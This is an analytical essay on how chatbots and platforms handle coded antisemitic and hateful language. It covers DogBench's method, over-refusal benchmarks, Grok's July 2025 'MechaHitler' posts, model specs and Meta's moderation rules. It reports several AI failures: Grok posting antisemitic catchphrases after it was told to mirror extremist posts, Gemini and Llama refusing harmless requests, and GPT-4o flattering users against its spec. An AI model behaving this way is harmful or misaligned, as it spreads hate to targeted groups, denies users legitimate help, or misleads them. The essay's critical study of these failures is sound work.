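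Liu and colleagues separate implicit from explicit harm for only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. It refused 24.0% of the dog-whistle requests, gave harmless answers to 59.2%, implicitly harmful answers to 16.5%, and explicitly harmful answers to 0.3%. If only explicit harm counted, dog whistles would look much safer than open insults, which produced harmful answers 5.8% of the time. That comparison would also be unfair, because the scale for open insults covered some implicit harm. A fair test would give the grader the meaning of every term and use one scale for both sets.

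The published percentages also suggest that Liu and colleagues scored only part of their benchmark. Only one template is a neutral request for an opinion, so a model tested on all 223 dog whistles would have answered it 223 times. Four models have a harm rate of 2.78% or 5.56% on this template, which match 1 and 2 out of 36 but no whole number out of 223. The other results fit the same pattern. For example, GPT-OSS-20B's overall rate of 12.69% matches 228 harmful answers out of 1,797, close to the 1,800 answers that 36 terms in 50 templates would produce.

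The results therefore seem to come from about 36 dog whistles and 35 explicit terms, which makes the finding about larger models weak. The two Qwen2.5 models differ by 0.9 percentage points, or about 16 answers out of 1,800, and a different selection of terms could easily reverse that. The two Llama models differ by three points, which is harder to dismiss, but they are only one pair.

The choice of the 36 terms matters a great deal, because the full list mixes obvious conspiracy theories with "school choice", "property rights" and "public school". If a chatbot wrote an ordinary argument for letting parents choose their children's school, the grader could mark it as implicitly harmful because the glossary gives "school choice" a hidden meaning. Many people sincerely support school choice and might want help with a speech about it. An open insult has no comparable use, so a model can easily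 decline to write in favour of it. The two sets of terms therefore differ in whether they have legitimate uses, as well as in how well they hide hostility.

The mixture of slogans and terms for groups of people also makes the results on stance hard to interpret. Dog-whistle requests had a harm rate of 21.25% when they favoured the term, 15.29% when they were neutral and 13.50% when they opposed it. Liu and colleagues conclude that supportive requests increase harm and critical ones reduce it. But arguing for a slogan such as "law and order" may spread its coded meaning, whereas with a term for a group, such as "bankers", the danger comes from arguing against the group. Averaging over both kinds hides this difference, which may explain why so many answers to the opposing requests still counted as harmful.

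People who checked 500 of the grades agreed with 92.6% of them, so Claude seems to have followed its instructions fairly well. This doesn't show whether the instructions drew the line in the right place. Liu and colleagues also repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with the randomness in its answers turned off, and the gap remained. However, the four figures for explicit terms in that check are identical to those for Llama 3.1 70B in the main test, so the researchers may have copied the wrong row.

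Even if half of the answers marked harmful were ordinary political arguments, about one answer in 12 would still have promoted something hostile. That rate is a problem for a widely used chatbot, though templates that ask for propaganda or jokes about a dog whistle probably produce harmful answers more often than everyday requests do. The newest models in the test date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

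Asking models to explain a coded term seems much safer than asking them to write with it. Six of the ten models gave no harmful answers to the single neutral opinion template, which asks for a term's implicit meaning, and the worst, Llama 3.1 70B, gave only two.

The grades don't record whether those explanations were correct, so DogBench can't separate models that didn't know a code from models that knew it and used it anyway. Researchers could ask each model what a term means, then compare its harm rates for the terms it can and can't explain. The terms a model can explain should produce more harm if Liu and colleagues are right about the larger models, and less if ignorance is the main problem. In the second case, giving the model definitions would help.

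### Refusing harmless requests

DogBench counts every refusal as safe, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Llama 3.1 8B refused 39% of the role-play requests, far more than any other kind. Yet about 26% of the role-play answers it did give were harmful, the same share as for jokes, so its refusals evidently didn't stop it from producing coded propaganda. If the coded terms included ordinary phrases, some of the requests it refused were probably harmless.

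Two older benchmarks measure over-refusal. XSTest, from 2023, contains 250 harmless prompts, many of which look dangerous because of a single word. The standard example asks how to "kill" a Python process, that is, stop a computer program. Llama 2 with its original instructions refused outright more than a third of the harmless prompts. OR-Bench, from 2024, contains 80,000 automatically generated prompts. Models that refused more of its toxic prompts generally refused more of its harmless ones too.

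A request containing a dog whistle looks harmless but may not be, which is the opposite of the problem posed by an XSTest prompt. Training a model to look past alarming words reduces over-refusal but doesn't help it notice innocent-looking coded terms. Training it to refuse any request containing a term from a glossary of dog whistles would lower its harm rate on DogBench, but students could then struggle to get help with an essay on the Federal Reserve, which is also in the glossary.

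Newer training methods can make models both safer and more helpful, as OpenAI's safe-completion training did for GPT-5. That result covers sensitive requests in general, so it is only indirect evidence about coded language.

Complaints about over-refusal have continued. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) relays reports that Google's Gemini app began blocking ordinary creative writing after an update in late August 2026. One user said the app treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a text format, as a security risk. Users blamed filters that reacted to isolated words. The app's rating on Google's app store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

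These user reports are weak evidence, because people who get a refusal are far more likely to post about it than people who get an answer, and because the users were guessing about how the filters work. The reports suggest that over-refusal is still a problem for at least one major chatbot, but they can't show how common it is. They also don't concern dog whistles. The closest evidence there is still the Gemini output that Google's interface blocked during Kruk and colleagues' dog whistle research.

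The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open models on antisemitic and extremist prompts. Its study, *Safety Divide*, scored how often the models refused to create harmful content, how often they tried to get around their safety rules, and how often they produced harmful content. Scoring refusals separately from harm is better than reporting a single harm rate, but none of the three measures covers harmless requests.

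A better benchmark would put the same coded term into several kinds of request, such as explaining it, translating a post that contains it, writing its history, criticising it and turning it into a slogan. It would also include the term's literal uses, to expose models that refuse whenever they see the word. Researchers could then report both harmful answers and over-refusals for each term. XSTest measures both for openly alarming words such as "kill", because it contains 200 unsafe prompts alongside the harmless ones, but DogBench doesn't do so for dog whistles.

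### When Grok used a code itself

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, used an antisemitic code in public replies on his social network X. It praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and responded to a Jewish-sounding surname with "every damn time". The last phrase is a version of "every single time", which antisemites use to suggest that whoever is behind something bad will turn out to be Jewish. Because each word is ordinary, someone who didn't know the phrase would have seen only an odd remark about a name.

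xAI apologised later that week and blamed a software update. The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* quotes the company's timeline, which begins at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. The faulty code ran for 16 hours, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, so it was live until about 3 pm the next day.

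The update had restored old instructions, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and one to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the reply. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's conclusion that the code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. xAI considered the fault independent of the underlying language model. Musk had earlier called Grok "too compliant to user prompts", as quoted in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.

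xAI's explanation is a plausible account of why the posts appeared when they did. A chatbot that imitates an extremist's tone will probably imitate the extremist's codes as well. But the quoted instructions don't mention Jews. Grok must have picked up the catchphrase, and the habit of attaching it to a surname, from its training data or from the posts it was answering. Running the same instructions on neutral posts would help separate these explanations. If the phrase still appeared, the language model would be a large part of the problem.

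The old instructions also pushed Grok in a direction xAI had recently chosen. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that over the 4 July weekend the company had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek thinks Grok's training, including its instructions, and the material it draws on probably both contributed. That seems more likely than a fault confined to one software update.

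xAI's first response was to delete posts and block hate speech before Grok could publish it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). A filter should easily catch praise for Hitler. To catch "every damn time", it would have to know the catchphrase and notice that Grok was talking about a surname.

### What developers want their models to do

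OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the revision, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A newly invented code is one such situation, since nobody could have written a rule about it in advance.

The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected. Both principles plausibly cover people who will read a caption after the user posts it, but a model can predict their reactions only if it can interpret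 the coded language.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version of the Spec with the old one and describes guidance that bears more directly on ambiguous requests. The model should cover the possible meanings where it can, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. It should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. The Spec's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. Someone about to post an antisemitic catchphrase without recognising it would presumably also want the model to check.

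The model isn't supposed to decide what the user "really" wants. It can point out an overlooked consequence, but the user decides what to do, within OpenAI's safety limits. This is a reason to mention a coded meaning rather than silently rewrite the request or assume the user has bad intentions.

The Spec also has a new section on using context, such as earlier conversations and stored memories, to understand what a user intends. If a user has spent half an hour complaining about overdraft fees, "bankers" almost certainly has its literal meaning. Mowshowitz notes that the model is also supposed to avoid overgeneralising from a user's history. For example, it shouldn't suspect coded language every time a user mentions a bank because they made one offensive joke last month.

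*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that the February 2025 version had separate rules for hateful content and for requests to transform text that the user supplies. The distinction is useful for coded language because a moderator who asks for a translation of a hateful post needs it to keep the coded meaning, while someone who asks for a new post with the same meaning is asking the model to produce more hateful content. Mowshowitz considers the 2026 version similar to its predecessor in practice, so the distinction probably remains.

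Sometimes only one side of a political dispute considers a phrase coded. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* stresses human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and says models should follow the applicable instructions even when some people disagree with the result. Under that approach, a model should normally help a user write a speech about "sex-based rights" and shouldn't treat the phrase alone as proof of hostility towards transgender people.

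The 2025 version of the Spec also contains a rule that might have helped Grok. Quoted text and outside material, such as a post on X, have no authority over the model unless a higher-level instruction gives them some. Grok's old instructions did nearly the opposite by asking it to reflect the posts it was answering.

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts more emphasis on character and virtue, while OpenAI relies more on rules of action. The version published in January 2026 suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message, then choosing the response that would be best across the whole group. It also treats an unhelpful answer as a real drawback, so refusing isn't automatically the safe choice.

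Most people who ask a chatbot what a dog whistle means are probably students, parents, moderators or people who have received abuse, and a neo-Nazi who asks can easily find the answer elsewhere. Explaining it is therefore a good policy, even though a few users will have bad motives. People who ask for ten catchier versions of the same dog whistle are a different group, and answering would give the worst of them new material.

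A company's models may not follow its published guidance. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the Spec prohibited this. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. Ambiguous codes are difficult cases, so they are a good test of whether the general principles are enough.

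### Five responses to one request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about how "the bankers" always win, to post on a neighbourhood page. Most people who ask for this are probably annoyed with banks, but "bankers" is also an antisemitic dog whistle. The chatbot could respond in several ways:

| Response | If the user means banks | If the user means Jews |
|---|---|---|
| Write a joke about banks | Gets what they asked for | Gets a joke that is little use as an insult |
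| Write the joke and mention the coded meaning | Avoids a misunderstanding, but may feel accused | Learns little or nothing |
| Ask what the joke should be about | Has to answer a question first | Can give a false answer |
| Joke about fees, but leave out secret control of governments | Loses very little | Doesn't get the part they wanted |
| Decline | Loses a harmless joke | Has to write their own |

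Unlike a moderator, a chatbot can choose the wording. A joke about a bank that charges customers for being poor is hard to read as an attack on Jews. A joke about a few bankers who secretly run every government is much easier to read that way, because it repeats an old conspiracy theory. The chatbot can write the first kind of joke, which answers the literal request and removes most of the ambiguity, without asking about the user's motives. The user could still edit the joke to make it antisemitic, but the chatbot would have contributed little to that version.

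Mentioning the coded meaning is more useful when the user has supplied the risky wording. If a user asks the chatbot to polish a line about bankers "pulling the strings", the chatbot can briefly note that many readers will see an antisemitic stereotype, which gives the user a reason to change it. Adding such a note to every joke about a bank would irritate users and suggest that ordinary complaints about banks are antisemitic.

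Asking about a user's purpose has limited value because a user with bad intentions can claim to be a researcher, and the chatbot can't check. Asking what the joke should be about works better because the answer, such as "overdraft fees", changes what the chatbot writes whether or not the user is honest.

Partial help makes sense when a request mixes a harmless aim with a harmful element. For example, the chatbot can write about bank bonuses, leave out a secret world government, and explain the omission in a sentence. Declining makes sense once the conversation makes the coded meaning clear, as when the user asks for the bankers to have Jewish names. It also makes sense when the user wants a slogan built on a code with no ordinary meaning, because there is no literal request to answer. Even then, the chatbot can explain what the code means and why it won't use it.

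Some of these responses work only if a person reads the whole answer. If a company's software copies the chatbot's output straight onto a web page, a warning about the coded meaning could appear as part of the joke, or a question could appear instead of a joke. It is better for the chatbot to write an unambiguous joke about banks there. For wording that can't be made safe, the company could have the chatbot return an error that its software sends to an employee.

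## Choosing a rule and an action when the meaning is uncertain

A chatbot can word a joke about bankers so that it is clearly about banks, but a platform has to judge words that somebody has already posted. The platform needs a rule defining which meanings it forbids. It also has to decide how certain it must be before acting, because it often can't tell whether a coded post breaks the rule.

### Intent, effect or audience

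Some antisemites use the juice box emoji for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews", according to CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism. Suppose a row of juice boxes appears in the comments under a synagogue's video of a children's party. The platform could judge what the writer meant, what the comment is likely to cause, or how a defined audience would read it, in this case Jewish users who know the code and have watched the video.

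| Who wrote the comment | Intent rule | Effect rule | Audience rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antisemite whom other users start to copy | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| An antisemite, months later, when hardly anyone is reading | Remove | Leave up | Remove |
| A teenager who copied the emoji without knowing the code | Leave up | Remove if others are joining in | Remove |
| A parent, when the video shows children drinking juice | Leave up | Leave up | Probably leave up |

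The intent rule is the fairest to writers, since nobody breaks it by accident. But a platform can't see what a writer meant, and a code gives the writer an innocent explanation. The effect rule is closest to what moderators care about, but the effects of one comment are very hard to predict, and the same words could be acceptable one week and forbidden the next. The audience rule doesn't require the platform to know a writer's intent or predict a comment's effects, but people can break it without knowing, and the verdict depends on which audience the platform chooses.

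A rule based on how the audience understands a comment also needs a limit, or any group could get a phrase banned by taking offence at it. The Oversight Board has repeatedly held that protecting people from offence is not, on its own, a legitimate reason to restrict speech. The platform should therefore ask whether the audience would understand the comment as something the rules forbid, such as mocking murdered Jews, rather than whether they would dislike it.

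A platform can also apply one rule to the post and another to the account. It could remove the teenager's comment because of how readers would take it, but suspend an account only if it has evidence of intent, such as a history of similar comments.

### Meta's rules on implied meanings

Under Meta's Community Standards, the company may remove posts with "ambiguous or implicit language" when additional context allows it to reasonably understand that they break the rules. The Oversight Board quoted this clause in its decision on the monkey emoji. The clause is an audience rule with Meta as the audience, and it doesn't specify how much context is enough.

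Meta's rule on veiled threats is more specific. It requires both a "threat signal" and a "contextual signal", such as local experts confirming that the statement could lead to imminent violence. This adds a test of likely effect, so a menacing phrase isn't enough by itself.

In July 2024 Meta adopted a rule for a single disputed word. Meta's *Update from the Policy Forum on our approach to ‘Zionist’* (2024) explains that "Zionist" usually refers to supporters of a political movement, whom users may criticise, but that some people use it as a substitute for Jews or Israelis, whom the hate speech policy protects. Meta had previously treated it as a substitute in only two situations: when a post compared Zionists to rats, and when the context made the meaning clear, as in "Today the Jews celebrate Passover. I hate those Zionists." The new rule also covers posts that:

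- claim Zionists run the world or control the media
- compare them to pigs, filth or vermin
- call for physical harm to them
- deny their existence
- mock them for having a disease.

Meta consulted 145 outside experts and organisations and found "nothing approaching a global consensus" on what "Zionist" means, so it based its rule on the kind of attack. A post that accuses Zionists of secretly controlling the media repeats an old conspiracy theory about Jews, so the word is much more likely to mean Jews there than in a post about Israeli elections. Using context this way is sensible, though Meta published no figures for how often the word means Jews in each kind of post.

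Parts of the rule also differ in how much legitimate speech they restrict. The ban on calls for violence removes little that Meta would otherwise allow, because Meta forbids serious threats against anyone. But someone who compares Zionists to pigs, and means only supporters of the Israeli government, will lose a post that Meta would presumably have left up if it had named another political movement.

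Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Joint Statement Supporting Meta's Decision* (2024) welcomed the rule as a response to an "antisemitism loophole" and urged YouTube, TikTok, X and others to follow. 7amleh (2024), a Palestinian digital rights group, objected with Jewish Voice for Peace and other organisations that the rule would probably encourage people to conflate a political ideology with Jewish or Israeli identity. The rule's text allows most criticism of Zionism, so the objection is stronger as a prediction about enforcement. Meta acknowledges that reviewers often have limited context and that extra distinctions make its policies harder to apply accurately.

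Meta forbids comparing a nationality to criminals, but people often name a nationality when they mean its government or army, as in "the Americans". Meta therefore asked the Oversight Board how to treat statements such as "Zionists are war criminals".

### The decision on "From the river to the sea"

The Oversight Board's *Posts That Include “From the River to the Sea”* (2024) dealt with a slogan that some people hear as a call for Palestinian freedom and others as a call to destroy Israel. Users had posted three items on Facebook in November 2023, soon after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza. One was a comment with the slogan as a hashtag, along with "#DefundIsrael" and hearts in the colours of the Palestinian flag. Another was an image of watermelon slices spelling out the slogan, and the third was a Canadian group's statement of solidarity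 with Palestinians of all faiths.

Every member of the Board agreed that the three posts should stay up, because they expressed solidarity and didn't call for violence or mention Hamas. The members disagreed about posts that contain the slogan with nothing to clarify it.

The majority reasoned that the slogan is older than Hamas and has several meanings, including equal rights and an end to the war. They concluded that Meta should remove a post only if something else in it breaks the rules, such as "go back to Poland" or a picture of a paraglider, which recalls the October attack. The minority replied that Hamas had put the slogan in its 2017 charter, and that the attack had changed what it conveys. They wanted Meta to presume that the slogan glorifies Hamas unless there are clear signs that the writer doesn't endorse Hamas or the attack.

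The evidence on how people used the slogan mostly supports the majority, although the minority's argument is reasonable in principle because words do change their meaning after major events. On large public Facebook pages, groups and accounts, English uses rose from 1,400 in the six months before the attack to 82,082 between the attack and 23 March 2024. Researchers working for the Board found posts that drew attention to the war's effects on Palestinians, called for a ceasefire or supported Palestinian rights, and none that explicitly called for the death of Jews or supported the attack. But they couldn't see posts that Meta had already removed, so they probably undercounted hostile uses.

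The majority also opposed using the slogan to send posts to review. This seems too strict, since a review doesn't have to end in removal. But if reviewers wrongly removed 2% of 82,000 posts, about 1,640 people would lose legitimate political speech. Requiring a second sign of hostility before review would avoid most of these mistakes.

### The Rabat test and clear rules

To judge the risk of incitement, the Oversight Board used six factors from the Rabat Plan of Action, a United Nations document on when advocacy of hatred becomes incitement:

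1. The context of the statement.
2. The speaker's position or status.
3. Whether the speaker intends to incite.
4. The content and form of the statement.
5. How widely it spreads.
6. How likely harm is.

The test therefore combines intent and effect, and a large audience is not enough to decide a case. The watermelon image had about 8 million views, but the Board didn't count this in favour of removal because the risk of harm was unclear.

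The Rabat test assigns no weights to its six factors. The majority and the minority considered all six and disagreed, mainly over how much the October attack had changed the context. The test is useful as a list of things a reviewer should examine, but it doesn't include a method for deciding close cases.

International human rights standards also require rules to be clear enough for people to know how to behave and for enforcers to know what to restrict. These standards bind governments, but the Board applies them to Meta because the company has committed to respecting human rights. A rule based on intent is easy for writers to follow but hard for reviewers to enforce. Banning a list of phrases is easier for reviewers and just as easy for writers, but it removes many harmless posts. Under the minority's proposal, people who wanted to show solidarity with Palestinians would have to know to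 distance themselves from Hamas in their posts.

Secret lists of codes make rules even harder to follow, which is another reason to publish the general rule and tell users which expression led to a removal.

### How certain the platform should be

Once a platform has a rule, it can compare the expected costs of its two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a post has the harmful meaning, M the cost of missing a harmful post and W the cost of wrongly removing a harmless one. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of p × M, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W. Removal is therefore the better choice when:

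p > W ÷ (W + M)

If a miss is four times as costly as a wrongful removal, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. If a wrongful removal is four times as costly, it is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. The earlier example of the word "cosmopolitan" produced three probabilities of an antisemitic meaning, depending on who was posting:

| Account | Probability | Decision if a miss is four times as costly | Decision if a wrongful removal is four times as costly |
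|---|---|---|---|
| Travel writer | 0.05 | Leave up | Leave up |
| Unknown account | 0.53 | Remove | Leave up |
| Account with suspicious earlier posts | 0.91 | Remove | Remove |

Two people can therefore agree about what the unknown account probably meant and still disagree about removing the post. The weight given to each kind of error should also vary with the content. A possible threat against a named person justifies a much lower threshold for removal than a possible insult in a joke.

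The formula requires the actual probability that a post has the harmful meaning, which most classifiers don't provide. Perspective API's toxicity score, for example, can be very low for a post that is almost certainly coded. Nobody has measured how much harm a wrongful removal or a miss does, either. The formula is still useful because it shows what a threshold implies. A platform that announces a threshold of 0.8 is in effect treating one wrongful removal as being as bad as four misses, and people can argue about whether that is right.

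### Meta's change in January 2025

Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's filters would need much higher confidence to remove posts. He also changed which posts the filters act on. He said they would focus on illegal and "high-severity" violations, while Meta would wait for a report before acting on less serious ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*.

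Meta put hateful conduct in the second group. It told the Oversight Board that its systems can still detect possible violations, but that removals now depend on reports from users and escalations from Trusted Partners, outside organisations that can alert Meta to harmful content. Meta may still remove hateful posts proactively in countries in crisis. Its classifiers also prioritise explicit violations to reduce wrongful removals.

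For coded posts, this change matters more than the higher threshold. Most readers don't notice a dog whistle, so they don't report it, and sympathisers don't report it because they like it. The remaining readers, who recognise the code and object to it, may never see the post. In a group made up of sympathisers, a post could have a 99% probability of being antisemitic and still receive no reports.

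Reports aren't good evidence of a violation either. The comment with the river slogan, which the Board allowed, was reported by about one person for every 750 views. The Brazilian football video with the monkey emoji, which the Board wanted removed, was reported by about one person for every 1,800 views. The watermelon image was reported by 937 people, but that was only one for every 8,500 views. Three posts can't establish a pattern, but ranking these by report rate would have put a permitted comment first.

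Meta says the new approach worked. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that enforcement mistakes fell by about half, while the low share of violating content was largely unchanged in most problem areas. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* specifies that the drop in mistakes was in the United States. It adds that Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook that quarter, the fewest since 2018.

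Halving mistakes benefits the people whose posts would otherwise have been removed. But a company that removes far fewer posts will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgement hasn't improved. The digital rights organisation SMEX also points out that Meta changed how it assesses hate speech at the same time, so the figures probably don't reflect what is on its platforms. Content that Meta no longer forbids isn't counted as a violation, and neither are coded posts that reviewers fail to recognise.

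The Board also criticised the process, expressing concern that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had not said publicly what human rights checks, if any, it had carried out beforehand (quoted in Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*).

### Why a second opinion can't find missed posts

Since January 2025 Meta has also used language models more widely to check moderation decisions, mainly for content its systems have flagged for removal. The effect depends on which posts the model checks.

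Consider again the invented classifier that flagged 150 of 1,000 posts, including 60 of the 100 hostile ones. Suppose a language model correctly recognises 90% of hostile posts and wrongly objects to 20% of harmless ones:

| | Hostile posts removed | Harmless posts removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 60 | 90 | 40% | 60% |
| Language model checks flagged posts | 54 | 18 | 75% | 54% |
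| Language model judges all posts | 90 | 180 | 33% | 90% |

Checking the flagged posts with the language model prevents 72 wrongful removals but also clears six hostile posts. That is an excellent tradeoff if wrongful removal is the main concern. The check can lower recall but can't raise it, because the language model never receives the 40 hostile posts that the classifier missed.

If the model checks every post, it finds most of those 40 but removes twice as many harmless posts as the classifier did. The real increase might be smaller, since harmless posts that the classifier passed are probably easier to judge. A platform that wants to find coded posts should therefore have the model read some of the posts the classifier didn't flag, and send any that the model flags for another check instead of deleting them.

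Meta may later use AI for more than second opinions. In March 2026 it announced that it would deploy more advanced AI enforcement over the next few years (Meta, 2026). The announcement emphasised scams and illegal content, so it is unclear how much attention coded hatred will get.

### Sending a post to someone who can judge it

Many platforms send uncertain posts to human reviewers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the basic rule, which is to hand over a case when the reviewer is at least as likely as the model to be right. If a model has a 70% chance of being right about a coded post, it should hand the post to a reviewer who knows the code and is right 90% of the time, but not to one who doesn't know the code and is right 55% of the time.

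Reviewers' accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. They built a system that tracks a reviewer's recent results and sends that reviewer fewer cases when their accuracy drops. The system outperformed standard methods, including on hate speech, but the reviewers in those tests were simulated.

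The evidence for using regional reviewers is fairly good. In the five-country study of English posts, annotators were least likely to answer "I don't know" about posts from their own country, and a reviewer who didn't speak Portuguese made the first decision on the Brazilian emoji post. But regional knowledge isn't always enough, since fluent Arabic speakers twice removed a post that openly reclaimed slurs. Regional knowledge may also become scarcer. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta will rely less on the contractors that supply many of its reviewers.

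Review takes time as well, and unfamiliar language can quickly increase the amount needed. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, tested a system that allowed posts scoring below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to reviewers. They chose these thresholds on English posts so that it would allow at most 5% of hateful posts and flag at most 10% of harmless ones. Then they gave it 3,017 posts in English and in a mixture of Tamil and English:

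| | English | Tamil and English |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% |

The action changed for 26.5% of the posts, although their meaning was meant to stay the same. The system became more cautious, but the number of reviews more than doubled. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also tried sending a post to review whenever its two versions led to different actions. This reduced automatic errors but led to even more reviews.

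A platform could adapt that idea to codes by judging a post with and without a definition of the suspected code, and reviewing the post if the verdicts differ. Nobody has tested this, and it would work only for codes the platform had already identified.

A platform can get information more easily from the account's history and the surrounding thread. In the "cosmopolitan" example, considering the account alone raised the probability from 0.05 to 0.91, and people often changed their judgements of Reddit comments when they saw the preceding comment. A platform still has to allow for people who argue with extremists every day, because their accounts may contain many of the same words.

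### Actions short of removal

Limiting a post's reach may offer no advantage over leaving it up or removing it. Suppose p is the probability that the post is hostile, and that leaving up a hostile post and removing a harmless one each count as a loss of 1. The expected loss is then p if the post stays up and 1 − p if it is removed. If limiting reach prevents half the harm of a hostile post and destroys half the value of a harmless one, its expected loss is always 0.5. Since p and 1 − p can't both exceed 0.5, either leaving the post up or removing it will be at least as good.

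Limiting a post's reach is useful only if the share of harm it prevents is larger than the share of legitimate value it destroys. If it prevented 70% of the harm and destroyed 30% of the value, its expected loss would be 0.3, and it would be the best choice for any probability of harm between 0.3 and 0.7. A platform might do this by still showing a post to the writer's followers but no longer recommending it to strangers. People under attack would then be less likely to see it. But an extremist's followers are the sympathisers, so the post would still reach the readers most likely to act on it.

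Hidden limits also make it harder for users to contest mistakes and would give them good reason for the suspicion that produces algospeak, so a platform should tell users when it limits their posts.

A prompt asks people to reconsider before or after they post. Instagram may notify users that it has flagged a comment and let them delete it. The Oversight Board encourages Meta to explore such measures for cases more ambiguous than the two emoji posts, provided that it checks whether they work. A prompt that explains the code would suit the teenager who copied the juice boxes without knowing what they meant. An antisemite would learn only that the platform recognises the emoji. Prompts are a small inconvenience to harmless users, so a platform can use them at a much lower probability of harm than removal would require. It could also easily measure the share of people who then delete or edit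 their posts.

Community rules let smaller groups set their own standards. A football forum could ban the monkey emoji in posts about players, while a wildlife group allows it. This helps precision because the share of hostile uses varies widely between communities, and local moderators often know the regulars. Community rules fail where the community itself is hostile, so a platform still needs minimum rules that no group can waive.

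Personal filters go further and let each user choose a threshold. Someone who has received months of abuse could hide anything with a 20% chance of being antisemitic, while a researcher could hide nothing. *Take the Power Back* (Luther, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) asked 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech what they wanted from such tools. The survey ran in three rounds so that participants could respond to each other's suggestions. They most wanted filters for conversations, such as comments, and for feeds that an algorithm selects. For every filter, they wanted to be able to see what it had hidden and reverse its decisions.

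Luther and colleagues also cite a representative survey of 984 US adults, who preferred personal tools to platform decisions. Both results concern preferences. The activists imagined a tool without having to consider feasibility, so the study can't show how much abuse a real filter would stop.

Simple word filters work poorly against codes because users must know a term before they can block it. The tool FilterBuddy reduces the work by generating spelling variants and letting people share lists. A language model could recognise a code from a description, though it would make the same kinds of mistakes as a platform's classifier.

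Even a perfect filter protects only the person who uses it. In the earlier calculation for a post with 10,000 readers, harm to Jewish readers who knew the code came to 424 units and harm through sympathisers to 530. If all those Jewish readers hid the post, more than half of the harm would remain. Personal filters are therefore useful alongside a platform's rules, especially for insults and painful jokes, but they are a poor substitute for removing incitement.

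### Demands for less and more enforcement

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wants tighter limits on automated moderation. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) accept that automation can spare people from reviewing horrific material and might become more accurate. But they argue that errors about language, culture and identity are predictable when companies use automation at scale, and that these errors fall heavily on marginalised groups.

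One of their figures, from internal Meta documents, is that systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". This presumably means that 77% of the Arabic posts the systems deleted were non-violent, not that they deleted 77% of all non-violent Arabic posts. Even so, a platform shouldn't remove posts automatically if three out of four removals are wrong, unless it considers a missed violation more than three times as bad as a wrongful removal.

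EFF recommends that automated systems help human moderators instead of replacing them, that companies audit these systems for bias, and that people decide appeals promptly. It also opposes laws that effectively force platforms to automate moderation. Wanting fewer mistaken removals is compatible with wanting firm rules against hatred. In January 2025, EFF welcomed, in theory, Meta's promise to automate less, but condemned its decision to allow more anti-LGBTQ+ speech.

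For coded language, the value of a right to a human appeal depends on who hears the appeal. Human reviewers upheld Meta's mistakes in both emoji cases. EFF's recommendation concerns people whose posts a company has wrongly removed, but someone who reports a coded threat and gets no response also needs a way to explain the code. In the three cases about the river slogan, automated tools closed the appeals of users who had reported the posts, without human review. If 937 users report the same post, a platform could combine their appeals and make one careful decision instead of rushing each one.

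In a comment to the Oversight Board in October 2026, CyberWell asked for more enforcement, with attention to coded language, to hatred in places such as usernames and audio, and to large accounts that repeatedly spread it. One of its examples is an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "- 6 million" followed by a juice box emoji. The emoji is coded, but the video makes its meaning clear. A system that misses this post needs to examine the picture and text together, and lowering the threshold for ambiguous posts would do little to help.

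Better detection of that kind should be acceptable to EFF too, because it doesn't require removing more harmless speech. The two organisations are more likely to disagree about a juice box with no video, where removing more antisemitic posts also means removing more harmless ones.

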